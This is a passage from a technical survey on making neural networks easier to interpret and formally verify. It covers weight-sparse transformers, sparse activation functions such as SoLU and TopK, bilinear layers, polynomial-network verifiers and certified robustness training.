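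The replication also tested whether circuits handle new cases the way the full model does. The prompts resembled "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", and the correct next word was the pronoun for the first person, here "him". During pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by using the first name, or by using the second name and choosing the opposite pronoun. The full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.81 even when both people had the same gender, so it could not have relied on the second method. The author repeated the pruning 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits were almost always wrong on same-gender prompts.

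Part of the problem is normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before each layer. When pruning removes most of the nodes, the stream's values shrink, so the rescaling amplifies whatever is left. A few nodes can then do what many nodes did together in the complete model. Holding the scale at its value in the complete model made the circuits much larger. It also made them handle same-gender prompts better in a large model but worse in a smaller one.

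The author blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself. That seems right, but the 16-fold difference comes from the same kind of pruning. Until someone repeats the comparison with a more faithful method, it is uncertain how much simpler the computations in sparse models are.

The criticism applies less directly to the circuits that Gao and colleagues interpreted by hand. They replaced ablated activations with averages, while the replication's author used zeros. Zeros gave smaller circuits, but the replication's author suspects that averages may be more faithful. The bracket circuit also passed a test on the complete model. But Gao and colleagues acknowledge that averages are a weak test too. In their early experiments, circuits had much more difficulty passing a stricter test that replaces each supposedly irrelevant activation with values from other inputs.

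### Describing single weights

Pruning can mislead because it removes thousands of nodes at once. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoid this by removing a single weight and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. They ask whether they can briefly describe when that weight matters.

The method sets a single weight to zero, runs the model on a large body of text, and records where the predictions change most. A language model then writes small Python functions to describe those places, such as one that checks whether the current token is `import` or `from`. To test a function, the researchers keep the weight only where the description applies and set it to zero everywhere else. If the description is right, this should restore most of the lost performance. They also do the reverse, keeping the weight only where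 the description doesn't apply, which should restore very little.

For example, suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0004. If restoring it only in the described places brings the increase down to 0.00004, the description recovers 90% of the effect. A weight passes if its best description recovers at least 75%, the reverse test recovers at most 25%, and the description covers no more than half of the text. The last condition rules out descriptions such as "always".

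The researchers applied this test to samples of nonzero weights from four models. The table shows the share that passed on one new text and the share that passed reliably across ten.

| Model | Passed on new text | Passed reliably |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on code by Gao and colleagues | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
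| Dense, trained on general text (Pythia-70m) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models are the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training data. In their summary, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim say that 12 to 31% of a sparse model's weights have a single short description, but their strictest test gives lower figures. By either measure, most of the nonzero weights have no such description.

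A weight in a dense model usually has a tiny effect, which makes it hard to describe reliably. Sparse models also did better when the researchers compared weights with similar effects, so effect size doesn't explain the whole difference. About a quarter of the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models passed reliably.

The descriptions can reveal more than a neuron's activity does. One neuron in the code model responds mostly to numbers, but the descriptions of its nine nonzero input weights separate one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers, among other things. A neuron in the sparse story model appears to detect verbs of speech such as "whispered". Some of its weights respond to those verbs, while others suppress the neuron on verbs of thought such as "believed".

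Describing when a weight matters doesn't explain what it does. The results also depend on which language model writes the functions. Changing that model shifted the share of weights that passed by up to 30 percentage points, although the ranking of the four models stayed the same. The functions can use only nearby tokens, so they may miss weights that depend on meaning. One weight from the quotation mark task failed completely when the function could use only the current token, but passed when it could also use the previous eight.

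### Pruning a dense model afterwards

Training a dense model and then deleting most of its weights would take much less computation. An early experiment did this with a small classifier of handwritten digits. It kept 539 of roughly 27,000 weights, yet was 90.5% accurate. Drawn as a diagram, the network had 963 nodes and 1,173 edges and was still difficult to follow. The diagram was clearer when the experimenters left the first layer dense and drew its weights as small images, which people can take in at a glance. That version was 93.5% accurate but kept 95% of the weights, so the number of weights was a poor measure of how readable the network was.

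*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) tested the idea on a much larger scale, with a transformer-based image classifier. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the classifier's weights, trained it further to recover accuracy, and then looked for the circuit behind each of 100 classes, such as "American alligator". To make the comparison fair, Zhang limited the amplification caused by normalisation and compared circuits that matched their own models equally well.

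On average, a circuit contained 15.0% of the nodes (more than 11,000) in the dense model and between 15.6% and 15.9% in the pruned models. The pruned circuits had about three or nine times fewer weights, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the model. Without the limit on amplification, the pruned circuits could look smaller than the dense ones. The replication included a warning about this kind of error.

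Zhang also checked that the circuits were meaningful. Pruning 70% of the weights without further training cut accuracy on alligators from 92% to 48%. Restoring only the deleted weights inside the alligator circuit brought accuracy back to 92%. Across all classes, restoring a class's own circuit reversed 93% of the drop in log-probability, while restoring the same number of weights elsewhere reversed at most 42%.

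Zhang suggests that sparse training lets a model organise its computation around the few connections available, whereas later pruning only removes connections from a computation that is already organised. This explanation is reasonable, but nobody has tested it by training the same image classifier with sparse weights from the start.

### Would these models suit a solver?

Xiao et al. and Baninajjar et al. found that simpler weights also help solvers. Zhang's results suggest that such changes don't necessarily help a person understand a network, although the studies used different networks and pruning methods.

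It is equally uncertain whether the sparse transformers would be easier for a solver to verify. Gao and colleagues removed a far larger share of the weights, but they worked with language models instead of small ReLU classifiers. They measured circuit size on sample prompts and didn't run a solver.

A few large weights can widen bounds as much as many small ones, so having few weights doesn't guarantee tight bounds either. Keeping only the largest quarter of the activations would also complicate a proof, because whether one activation is kept depends on all the others at that point.

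Attention is a bigger obstacle, as Somani (2026) found in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, which comes closest to formally verifying these models. For each of Gao and colleagues' quotation mark and bracket tasks, Somani trained a small ReLU network to imitate the circuit's behaviour over a limited set of simplified inputs. A solver then compared each imitation with a short program meant to explain it. The solver proved that the bracket program matched its imitation on all of these inputs, but found a counterexample to the quotation mark program, which had matched every example used to choose it. The proof applies only to the imitation, not to the sparse transformer.

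Somani also verified a quotation mark circuit in a modified, densely trained model the size of GPT-2 Small. The circuit has only three edges, though they connect much larger parts. The solver could not handle even this small circuit in its original form, because attention multiplies queries by keys and attention weights by values. The proofs became manageable only after Somani removed the normalisation and replaced the attention head's scoring with a fixed rule. Somani leaves combining this approach with sparse training for future work, and there appears to be no published proof about a complete weight-sparse transformer.

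Sparse training might make such replacements easier to find. In Gao and colleagues' quotation mark circuit, the head uses a single, nearly constant query channel. Fixing it at a constant value raised the loss on ordinary code by 0.000026, compared with 0.000147 for setting it to zero. With a constant query, the score is a multiple of the key, so one of the two multiplications disappears. The multiplication of the attention weight by the value remains, because both still depend on the input. A proof about the original model would also have to bound the error from fixing the query for every input in the set, which an average loss does not do.

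## Activation functions that leave few neurons active

Weight-sparse transformers limit how many connections each neuron has. Another approach keeps all the connections but lets only a few neurons be active on any one input. This leaves fewer neurons to interpret at a time and encourages each one to specialise. One way to limit how many neurons are active is to change the activation function, which turns a neuron's weighted sum of inputs into its output.

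A neuron that outputs zero has no effect on later layers, so a solver can ignore it if it stays at zero for every input in the set. Activation sparsity doesn't guarantee that.

### Softmax linear units

An early attempt came from the AI company Anthropic. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, wanted to build transformers in which more neurons respond to just one thing. Transformers at the time often used the GELU function, which is roughly x·σ(1.7x), where σ is the sigmoid function. They replaced the sigmoid with the softmax, which turns all the sums in a layer into positive shares that add up to 1:

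SoLU(x) = x·softmax(x)

A neuron's share is proportional to e^x, so a larger sum in one neuron lowers the shares of the others in its layer. If four neurons have the sums (4, 1, 4, 1), their shares are about 0.476, 0.024, 0.476 and 0.024, and their outputs are about (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02).

SoLU also weakens features that are spread over several neurons. The vectors (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) have the same length, but SoLU turns the first into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0) and the second into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), a quarter of its original length. This favors representing each feature with its own neuron.

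To test whether SoLU made neurons easier to interpret, the researchers rated 60 random neurons from each of five SoLU models and five ordinary ones, without knowing which model a neuron came from. They spent one or two minutes per neuron reading passages that activated it strongly. A neuron counted as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations.

In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 60% of the SoLU neurons passed, compared with about 35% of the ordinary ones. In the largest models, with 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters, the shares were 42% and 33%. That difference is only about five neurons and could be chance. The researchers suggest that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which are harder to recognise in a minute or two.

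### Features that normalisation brought back

Models that used SoLU alone performed only as well as ordinary models 30 to 50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues fixed this by adding layer normalisation after SoLU. Layer normalisation subtracts the average of the layer's values and divides by their spread. The SoLU models then matched ordinary models of almost the same size, and training was less than 1% slower.

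However, normalisation also amplifies weak activations. SoLU turns the sums (4, 4, 0, 0) into about (1.96, 1.96, 0, 0), and (1, 1, 0, 0) into about (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0). Normalisation then turns both results into (1, 1, −1, −1). The raters looked at activations before normalisation, where the second pattern looks faint, but it reaches the next layer as strong as the first. The model can therefore still spread a feature over many neurons and pass it on through small activations.

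The researchers found some evidence that this happens. One of them sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". After normalisation, the weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text. This was an informal check of one neuron, and the researcher knew which examples were which. But the result fits with the recovery in performance, which one would expect if the models needed superposition and normalisation let them use it again.

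Elhage and colleagues concluded that SoLU probably made some features easier to interpret and hid others. They still considered it an improvement, especially in early layers, where they had previously made almost no progress. They later became more pessimistic about their rating method, because a neuron can have one meaning when strongly active and several when weakly active.

### Keeping only the largest activations

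TopK, a stricter function, keeps the k largest activations in a layer and sets the rest to zero. *TopK Language Models* (2025) phases it in during training and leaves the last few layers dense to keep the model expressive. Some researchers use similar functions for speed. *Spark Transformer* (2025), for example, reduces computation by applying a statistical version of TopK to both neuron layers and attention.

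*Sparse Transformer* tested whether TopK makes neurons easier to interpret. Its main model has five layers and was trained on short children's stories. Each layer has 8,192 neurons, of which at most 8 can be active on any token. For each of 100 neurons, a language model described the text that most activated the neuron, then used the description to guess which of 20 new passages would activate it.

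| Model | Neurons per layer | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 8,192 | 86.6% |
| Dense, same width | 8,192 | 66.7% |
| Dense, same loss | 1,024 | 60.5% |

Random guessing would give 50%. The dense model of the same width did much worse than the TopK model, so the gain comes mostly from sparsity. But the test favoured passages that activated a neuron strongly, so it is less informative about weak activations.

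The TopK model's circuits were small. For 14 of 15 prompts, 50 or fewer neurons preserved at least 95% of the predicted word's probability when all other neurons were set to zero, and the median circuit had 12 neurons. Setting neurons to zero is less artificial here than in a dense model, because the average neuron is already at zero on about 999 of every 1,000 tokens.

The main drawback is width, since the TopK model needed eight times as many neurons as a dense model with the same loss. It also has to compute every neuron's sum to find the largest eight. Widening the layers further has diminishing returns. With 16,384 neurons per layer and 8 active, 22.9% of the neurons were almost never used.

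### Do ordinary neurons already work?

Ordinary language models may be sparse enough for some purposes. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) reports that larger models are typically sparser. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits of ordinary neurons can be as small as circuits of sparse autoencoder features.

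Earlier comparisons had made neurons look worse by using the neuron layer's output, where a weight matrix has already mixed the neurons together. Arora and colleagues used the activations before that mixing to study how the language model Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs. Their circuits were about 100 times smaller than those built from the layer's outputs. With a better method for estimating each neuron's contribution, about 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly.

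They also asked a version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Using their method, they found 257 important neurons. They picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing a group's activations changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the top answer became the capital of a different state.

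So a model doesn't need a special activation function to have small circuits, at least on simple tasks like these. But a small circuit can still consist of polysemantic neurons. Arora and colleagues also acknowledge that reasonably complete circuits have too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that ordinary neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features when they considered only the strongest activations, but clearly harder when they included weaker ones. Neurons also represented specific two-word phrases poorly. The best transcoder feature for a phrase responded most strongly to that phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the best neuron almost never did.

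Across 13 transcoders, around half of the active features in late layers were close copies of single neurons, but such copies were much rarer in early layers. Activation functions that leave few neurons active may therefore be most useful in early layers, which is also where Elhage and colleagues saw the biggest improvement from SoLU.

### An inactive neuron can still be unstable

Activation sparsity reduces branching only when inactive neurons are off by enough that no allowed change to the input can turn them on. Suppose a ReLU neuron computes z = x − 0.31 and the input is x = 0.3. Then z is −0.01 and the neuron is off. But if x can change by up to 0.05 in either direction, z ranges from −0.06 to 0.04, so the neuron is unstable and the solver may have to branch on it. If the neuron instead computed z = x − 0.4, z would range from −0.15 to −0.05, and the solver could ignore it.

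The necessary margin can be large. If a neuron reads 784 pixels with weights of 0.05 or −0.05, and each pixel can change by up to 0.1, its sum can change by up to 784 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 3.92. The neuron is guaranteed to stay off only if its sum starts at −3.92 or below. Penalising active neurons doesn't create such a margin, because a ReLU neuron with a sum of −0.01 already outputs zero and so incurs no penalty. The stability penalty that Xiao and colleagues used does reward a margin.

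*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) reports counts of stable and unstable neurons in classifiers of handwritten digits. The table shows averages per image when each pixel could change by 0.1. Two of the networks were trained with certified training, which minimises a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss.

| Network | Always off | Always on | Unstable | Time |
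|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, adversarial training | 875 | 3,383 | 546 | 135.7 s |
| Small, certified training | 3,130 | 1,553 | 121 | 3.5 s |
| Large, certified training | 17,576 | 30,176 | 312 | 46.3 s |

The two small networks have the same architecture, and the one with more inactive neurons was much faster to verify. But most neurons in the large network were always on, and the solver still took only a third as long on it as on the first network, which is a tenth of its size. The number of unstable neurons seems to matter more than the number of active ones. It isn't the only factor, because the solver could also rule out more of the wrong labels for the networks with certified training.

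A neuron can also become stable while the solver is running. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) describes a method for finding neurons that are stable on part of the input set. For example, if an earlier split leaves only values of x below 0.31, the neuron with z = x − 0.31 is off throughout that part, so the solver doesn't need to branch on it.

### When neurons compete

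A solver can determine whether a ReLU neuron is stable from that neuron's bounds alone, but with TopK it also has to compare the neuron with the others in its layer. Suppose a layer keeps only the larger of two activations, and the neurons' weighted sums range from 0.45 to 0.55 and from 0.43 to 0.53. Both neurons would be stable with ReLU because their sums are always positive. With TopK, either neuron could have the larger activation, so the first neuron's output could be zero or anything from 0.45 to 0.55.

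TopK's output also jumps, so a tiny change to the input can switch the first neuron from about 0.5 to zero. A ReLU neuron turns off gradually, so the error of its linear relaxation shrinks as the input set shrinks around a point where the neuron switches. Around a tie between TopK neurons, the error stays about as large as the activation itself.

TopK does keep one useful property of ReLU. Once the solver fixes which neurons stay active, the layer is affine, and the condition that one neuron has a larger pre-activation than another is a linear inequality. Tjeng and colleagues encode the maximum of several values with one yes/no variable per candidate, exactly one of which must be "yes". They first discard any candidate whose upper bound is below another candidate's lower bound.

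The same approach should work for TopK when it selects exactly k neurons. A solver could discard a neuron if at least k others have lower bounds above its upper bound. In the best case, it would prove that the same 8 neurons are always selected and ignore the other 8,184. But if 16 neurons have values so close that any 8 of them could be selected, there are 12,870 possible sets.

*CertMoE* (2026) addresses a similar problem in mixture-of-experts models, where a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. It certifies that the selected experts stay within a larger pool after every permitted change to the input, then checks the output of the network formed from that pool. This is easier to establish than that the router always selects the same experts. The method uses randomised smoothing, which relies on adding random noise, instead of a solver.

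Softmax has no sudden jumps, but every output depends on every input. If each of the earlier sums (4, 1, 4, 1) can change by up to 0.1 in either direction, the first neuron's share ranges from 0.427 to 0.526, and so does the third's. When a solver bounds the two shares separately, its bounds allow both to be 0.526 at once, even though shares cannot add up to more than 1.

In *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023) found that linear upper bounds on softmax can be "rather loose". They derived tighter bounds, but because these are curved, they suit convex optimisation better than fast linear bound propagation.

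SoLU also never sets a positive sum exactly to zero, so the solver cannot drop the nearly inactive neurons. But it can bound their outputs tightly. In the same example, the second neuron's output stays between 0.018 and 0.032, though the normalisation after SoLU may then widen this range.

### Solvers for curved functions

Recent solvers can branch on curved functions as well as on ReLU. Unlike ReLU, a curved function is still curved after a split, so each part needs upper and lower bounds. In *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) choose the split that leaves the least area between those bounds. They calculate good splits in advance and store them in a table.

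The tests used small colour photographs in which each pixel could change by 1/255, and excluded images that were too easy or had already been attacked successfully. For a GELU network with four layers of 100 neurons, branching raised the number of proofs from 44 to 82 out of 100. With 500 neurons per layer, it rose from 27 to 39.

The method also worked on vision transformers with one or two layers, which contain exponentials, divisions and multiplications. For the largest, it raised the number of proofs from 7 to 56, out of at most 69. But branching only on the ReLU neurons gave 55, so branching on the other operations added only one. Ladner and colleagues list the method as part of the α,β-CROWN solver.

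Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, still describe transformer verification as "at a very early stage". They improved the bounds on the products inside attention. A product has two standard flat upper bounds, a and b, and each is tighter for some inputs. The smaller bound equals a − ReLU(a − b), so the solver can use existing techniques for ReLU. They tested this on small text classifiers and on TinyBERT, a compact language model.

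SoLU and the normalisation after it use the same kinds of operations as these vision transformers, so a current solver could probably handle a small SoLU network. But no one appears to have published verification times for SoLU or TopK networks, and the extra width that TopK needs could offset some of the benefit. The main model in *Sparse Transformer* has 40,960 neurons across its five layers, compared with 5,120 in the dense model with the same loss. A solver would have to bound all 40,960 at every token before it could ignore any.

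## Bilinear and gated linear layers

Each neuron in a bilinear layer computes two weighted sums of the inputs and multiplies them together. This multiplication is the only nonlinear step. The layer has no activation function, whereas SoLU and TopK replace a network's activation function with a different one. In *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, Sharkey (2023) proposed using bilinear layers because they are easier to analyse mathematically than ordinary ones.

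Most current language models are already close to this design. According to *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), gated layers are the default in deployed models. A gated layer computes (Wx) ⊙ σ(Vx), where W and V are weight matrices, ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and σ is a curved function such as swish. A bilinear layer simply leaves out σ:

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

### From products to eigenvectors

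A neuron with weight vectors w and v outputs (w·x)(v·x) for input x. Multiplying this out gives a weighted sum of products of pairs of inputs, called a quadratic form and written xᵀBx. The entry of the matrix B in row i and column j is w_i v_j, the weight on x_i x_j.

Since x1·x2 equals x2·x1, we can replace each pair of mirrored entries in B with their average without changing the output. B is then symmetric, and every symmetric matrix has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, which are directions that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or flips. If the eigenvectors e1, e2, … have length 1 and the stretching factors (eigenvalues) are λ1, λ2, …, then

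xᵀBx = λ1(e1·x)² + λ2(e2·x)² + …

Each term depends on one direction in the input, so a reader can study the terms separately and add them up.

For example, a neuron with w = (1, 1) and v = (1, −1) has a matrix B whose rows are both (1, −1). Averaging the off-diagonal entries, −1 and 1, replaces both with 0 and leaves 1 and −1 on the diagonal. The eigenvectors are the two input axes, and the output is x1² − x2². If both inputs are between 0 and 1, raising x1 raises the output and raising x2 lowers it, which is hard to see from w and v.

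The same method works for a whole layer. To study one output, such as the score for the digit 5, we add up the neurons' matrices, weighted by how much each neuron contributes to that score, and find the eigenvectors of the total. This requires no data beyond the weights.

### What the eigenvectors look like

*Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) examines eigenvectors computed from the weights of classifiers with one bilinear layer. For handwritten digits, the most important eigenvectors looked like pen strokes or whole digits. Two of the main ones for the digit 5 detected its horizontal top stroke in different positions. Only a small fraction of the eigenvalues were large, and keeping just a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by only about 0.01%. Retraining from a different random start produced similar top eigenvectors.

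The eigenvectors also revealed a flaw in a classifier trained without added noise. Some of them had large weights on unusual pixels near the edge of the image. The researchers used this to design a pattern, confined to the edge, that made the classifier mistake other digits for a chosen one. This is good evidence that the eigenvectors show something the network uses.

One drawback is that squaring discards the sign, so an eigenvector responds equally to a pattern and its exact negative. The absolute value in LipNeXt has the same effect.

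Language models are harder to analyze because a middle layer has no outputs with obvious meanings, such as "the score for 5". Pearce and colleagues instead used features from sparse autoencoders, which brings data back into the analysis. In a six-layer model trained on children's stories, they found a circuit for negation. The circuit makes a positive word such as "good" more likely when a feature for words like "not" is active together with features that predict a negative word such as "bad". Either kind of feature has little effect alone. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge cherry-picking this example.

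In larger models, with up to 335 million weights, two eigenvectors were usually enough to approximate a feature's activation with a correlation above 0.75 when the feature was active. But the correlation depended heavily on the autoencoder. In one test, training the autoencoder 16 times longer raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, although its reconstruction error barely changed. An eigenvector is also not guaranteed to have a single meaning, because eigenvectors must be perpendicular to each other even when the network's features are not.

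Bilinear layers made the story model only slightly less capable. After the same number of passes through the training data, its loss was 1.337 with bilinear layers and 1.321 with SwiGLU, the usual gated layer. SwiGLU needed 6% fewer passes to reach the same loss, but with equal training time the losses were almost the same (1.337 with bilinear layers and 1.336 with SwiGLU).

*Tensor Methods for Language Models* says that a bilinear model must be trained from scratch. Pearce and colleagues found a possible way to convert an existing model instead, by gradually making the activation function in its gated layers linear. They tried this on TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion weights. After 400 million tokens of further training, its loss was about 0.05 higher than a control model's, and the gap was still shrinking.

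### Stacking bilinear layers

A network of bilinear layers computes a polynomial whose degree can double with each layer. The degree can reach 2^L after L layers. With ten layers, a single term can be a product of 1,024 inputs, and nobody could read such a polynomial term by term.

Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, developed a method that finds the important directions in all layers together. Their three-layer classifier for photographs of house numbers was 85.4% accurate, compared with 87.3% for a ReLU network, and the gap was similar at other depths. The method could remove about 70% of the three-layer network's internal dimensions without lowering accuracy. In the network's first two layers, most of the weight was on products of an input with a constant, so these layers were nearly linear. This let the researchers trace the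 last layer's eigenvectors back to recognisable digits. They expect deeper networks to be harder to interpret.

Polynomials also make it possible to compare whole networks using only their weights. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) derived a similarity score that equals 1 only if two networks compute the same function on every input, apart from a positive scale factor. They tested it on a classifier they had trained to answer "9" whenever an image contained a small black diamond. This training hardly changed the classifier's outputs on ordinary images, but the similarity score showed a clear change, especially for the output "9".

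A score of exactly 1 is therefore a proof about all inputs, which is the goal of verification. Any lower score is only an average over random inputs, so it doesn't limit how much two networks can differ in the worst case. The test also required a copy of the classifier from before the tampering.

*Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* (Riggs, 2026) also replaced the softmax in language models' attention with the product of two attention patterns. At about 500 million weights, the model needed about 4% more data than an ordinary one to reach the same loss. Allowing for differences in speed and size, Riggs estimates a range from 15% worse to 10% better. Smaller versions did much worse, perhaps because the training settings had been tuned for ordinary attention at that size. The change to attention caused most of the drop in performance, and bilinear and SwiGLU layers performed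 about equally well.

### What a solver gains and loses

Suppose a solver has to bound the output of the example neuron when both inputs are between 0 and 1. The first sum, x1 + x2, is between 0 and 2, and the second, x1 − x2, is between −1 and 1. Multiplying these ranges gives bounds of −2 and 2 on the output. In the eigenvector form, x1² is between 0 and 1 and −x2² is between −1 and 0, so the output is between −1 and 1, which is the exact range. The eigenvector form is easier to read and also gives a tighter bound here, but only if the solver uses it.

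The eigenvector form doesn't always give tighter bounds. A neuron with w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1) outputs x1·x2. If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, bounding the two factors separately gives the exact output range, 0 to 1. The neuron's eigenvector form is (x1 + x2)²/4 − (x1 − x2)²/4, the same formula that a KAN can use to multiply, and bounding its two terms separately gives a looser range of −0.25 to 1. A solver could compute both ranges and keep the tighter limit at each end.

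Bilinear layers also make some things harder for a solver. Like smooth activation functions, they have no linear regions, so a product is still curved after a split. A product also has two inputs, so the solver must choose which one to split and where. In the example, splitting at x1 − x2 = 0 gives interval bounds of −2 to 0 on one side and 0 to 2 on the other, so the overall range is no tighter. Shi and colleagues' solver can branch on products, but methods designed for ReLU don't apply.

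Finding the maximum output of even a single bilinear layer can be very hard. The max-cut problem, which is NP-hard, is to divide a set of points, some of them linked, into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. It can be written as a bilinear layer in which each point i has an input x_i between 0 and 1, and each link between points i and j has two neurons, x_i(1 − x_j) and x_j(1 − x_i). The two neurons sum to 1 if one input is 0 and the other is 1, and to 0 if the inputs are both 0 or both 1. The total over all links is linear in each input separately, so some combination of 0s and 1s always attains the maximum, which is the largest possible number of links between the groups. A solver that could always find this maximum quickly could also solve max-cut quickly.

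The difficulty of exact verification depends on the shape of the input set. In max-cut, each input has its own range, so the set is a box with 2^n corners for n inputs. *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar, 2026) measures changes by Euclidean distance instead. It counts the points on the decision boundary that an exact method must consider as candidates for the nearest one. For one hidden layer that squares its sums, there are typically only 2m candidates, where m is the smaller of the number of inputs and the number of neurons. This result also covers bilinear layers, since any product can be written as a difference of two squares.

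If the layer cubes its sums instead, the count is 3(2^m − 1). With m = 20, that is over three million candidates, compared with 40 for squares. The count also rises with depth. In examples with three inputs and squared sums, it was 6 with one hidden layer, 36 with two and 168 with three.

### Verifying polynomial networks

In *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks*, Abad Rocamora, Sahin and colleagues (2022) built the first verifier for polynomial networks. It uses branch and bound. Each layer of their networks multiplies the previous layer's output by a new weighted sum of the original inputs, so the polynomial's degree rises by one per layer instead of doubling.

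To get a lower bound, the verifier adds a term to the function that makes it convex, or bowl-shaped, so that a standard search can find its minimum. For inputs x_i between l_i and u_i, the added term is

α·Σ(x_i − l_i)(x_i − u_i).

This is never positive inside the box, so the new function is never above the original and its minimum is a safe lower bound. In the example neuron, α = 1 is the smallest value that makes the function convex. The function becomes 2x1² − x1 − x2, and its minimum of −1.125 is much closer to the true minimum of −1 than the −2 from bounding the factors separately. A refined version uses a different α for each input. With α = 0 for x1 and α = 1 for x2, the function becomes x1² − x2, and the bound is exactly −1.

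The most negative eigenvalue of the function's second-derivative matrix determines how large α must be. For a single bilinear layer, this matrix is twice the symmetric matrix whose eigenvectors Pearce and colleagues interpreted. Verification and interpretation can therefore start from the same matrix, but the solver uses only how negative its eigenvalues are, while interpretation requires eigenvectors with patterns a person can recognize.

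The table shows the share of images that the verifier proved robust with each kind of bound. The last column gives an upper limit on the share that are robust.

| Network and perturbation | Interval bounds | Convex bounds | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, degree 4, 0.015 | 0% | 96.3% | 96.4% |
| Digits, degree 4, 0.026 | 0% | 92.9% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-10, degree 2, 2/255 | 0% | 25.4% | 27.5% |
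| CIFAR-10, degree 4, 2/255 | 0% | 16.5% | 30.5% |

Interval bounds, which are useful for many ReLU networks, proved nothing here. The convex bounds worked very well on digits, though for perturbations much smaller than the 0.1 that Xiao and colleagues used. Abad Rocamora and colleagues say their method does not scale to high degrees, which is a serious problem for stacked bilinear layers. Nobody appears to have compared solver times on a bilinear network and a ReLU network trained for the same task.

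### Sparsely gated linear neurons

Bilinear layers usually perform slightly worse than the best ordinary layers. *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts* (Schug, 2026) describes a related layer that performs better, which suggests that a more readable design need not be less capable.

Each neuron in the layer's very large pool computes a plain weighted sum of the input. A separate gating network scores every neuron and selects the eight with the highest scores. The layer multiplies each selected neuron's sum by its score and adds up the results. It runs several such groups in parallel. To save computation, the gating network calculates each neuron's score by adding one entry from each of two short lists, so a million neurons require only 2,000 entries.

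Selecting neurons takes the place of an activation function. As long as the same neurons stay selected, the scores and the sums are both linear in the input, so the layer is a small bilinear layer. A solver could apply the methods for quadratics to it, but would first have to prove which neurons stay selected. As with TopK, the output can jump when the selection changes.

Schug compared language models of up to four billion weights at four compute budgets, using perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. With equal compute, models with the new layer had lower perplexity than models with ordinary dense layers and were competitive with mixture-of-experts models. Adding an activation function (ReLU, GELU or swish) to the neurons raised perplexity from 18.2 to between 20.6 and 21.1 in models with 1.2 billion weights.

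In this case, the mathematically simpler layer was also more capable. But it can take longer to train with the same amount of compute, because current chips are much faster at dense calculations. It also needs memory for all its neurons, even though the largest models use less than 0.1% of those neurons' weights on any one token.

The evidence that people can read the layer is weaker. Schug trained a four-layer model on children's stories and compared the scores of the selected neurons across tokens. Names had similar scores to other names, as did "dog" to other animals, but the closest matches for "wore" had no apparent connection with it. Schug also took prompts such as "The turtle was" and substituted the scores from a prompt about a different noun, which shifted the prediction only moderately towards that noun's adjective. Schug did not run the same analysis on an ordinary model, so the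 study doesn't show how much readability the new layer adds.

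## Robustness training and what it does to features

Robustness training keeps a network's ordinary layers but changes the goal of training. It tries to minimise the worst loss that any small change to a training image could cause, rather than the loss on the original image. Finding the exact worst case for every image would take far too long, so researchers approximate it with either a lower or an upper bound.

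Adversarial training searches for a change to the input that raises the loss, then trains on the changed input. The search may miss the worst change, so the loss it finds is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Certified training computes an upper bound on the worst-case loss and minimises that bound.

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) illustrate the gap with a small two-class network in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*. Over the whole input set, the wrong class's score stays at least 0.3 below the right one's, so the network is robust. But interval bounds allow the wrong score to be up to 0.6 higher than the right one. The usual two-class loss is ln(1 + e^d), where d is the wrong score minus the right one. The true worst loss is therefore 0.55, while the interval bound gives 1.04. An attack that reached only d = −0.5 would give 0.47.

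Certified training would keep changing this network even though it is already robust. It can lower the bound by making the network more robust or by changing the weights so that the bound is tighter. Tightening the bound makes these networks easy to verify, but it also restricts them.

### Training on intervals

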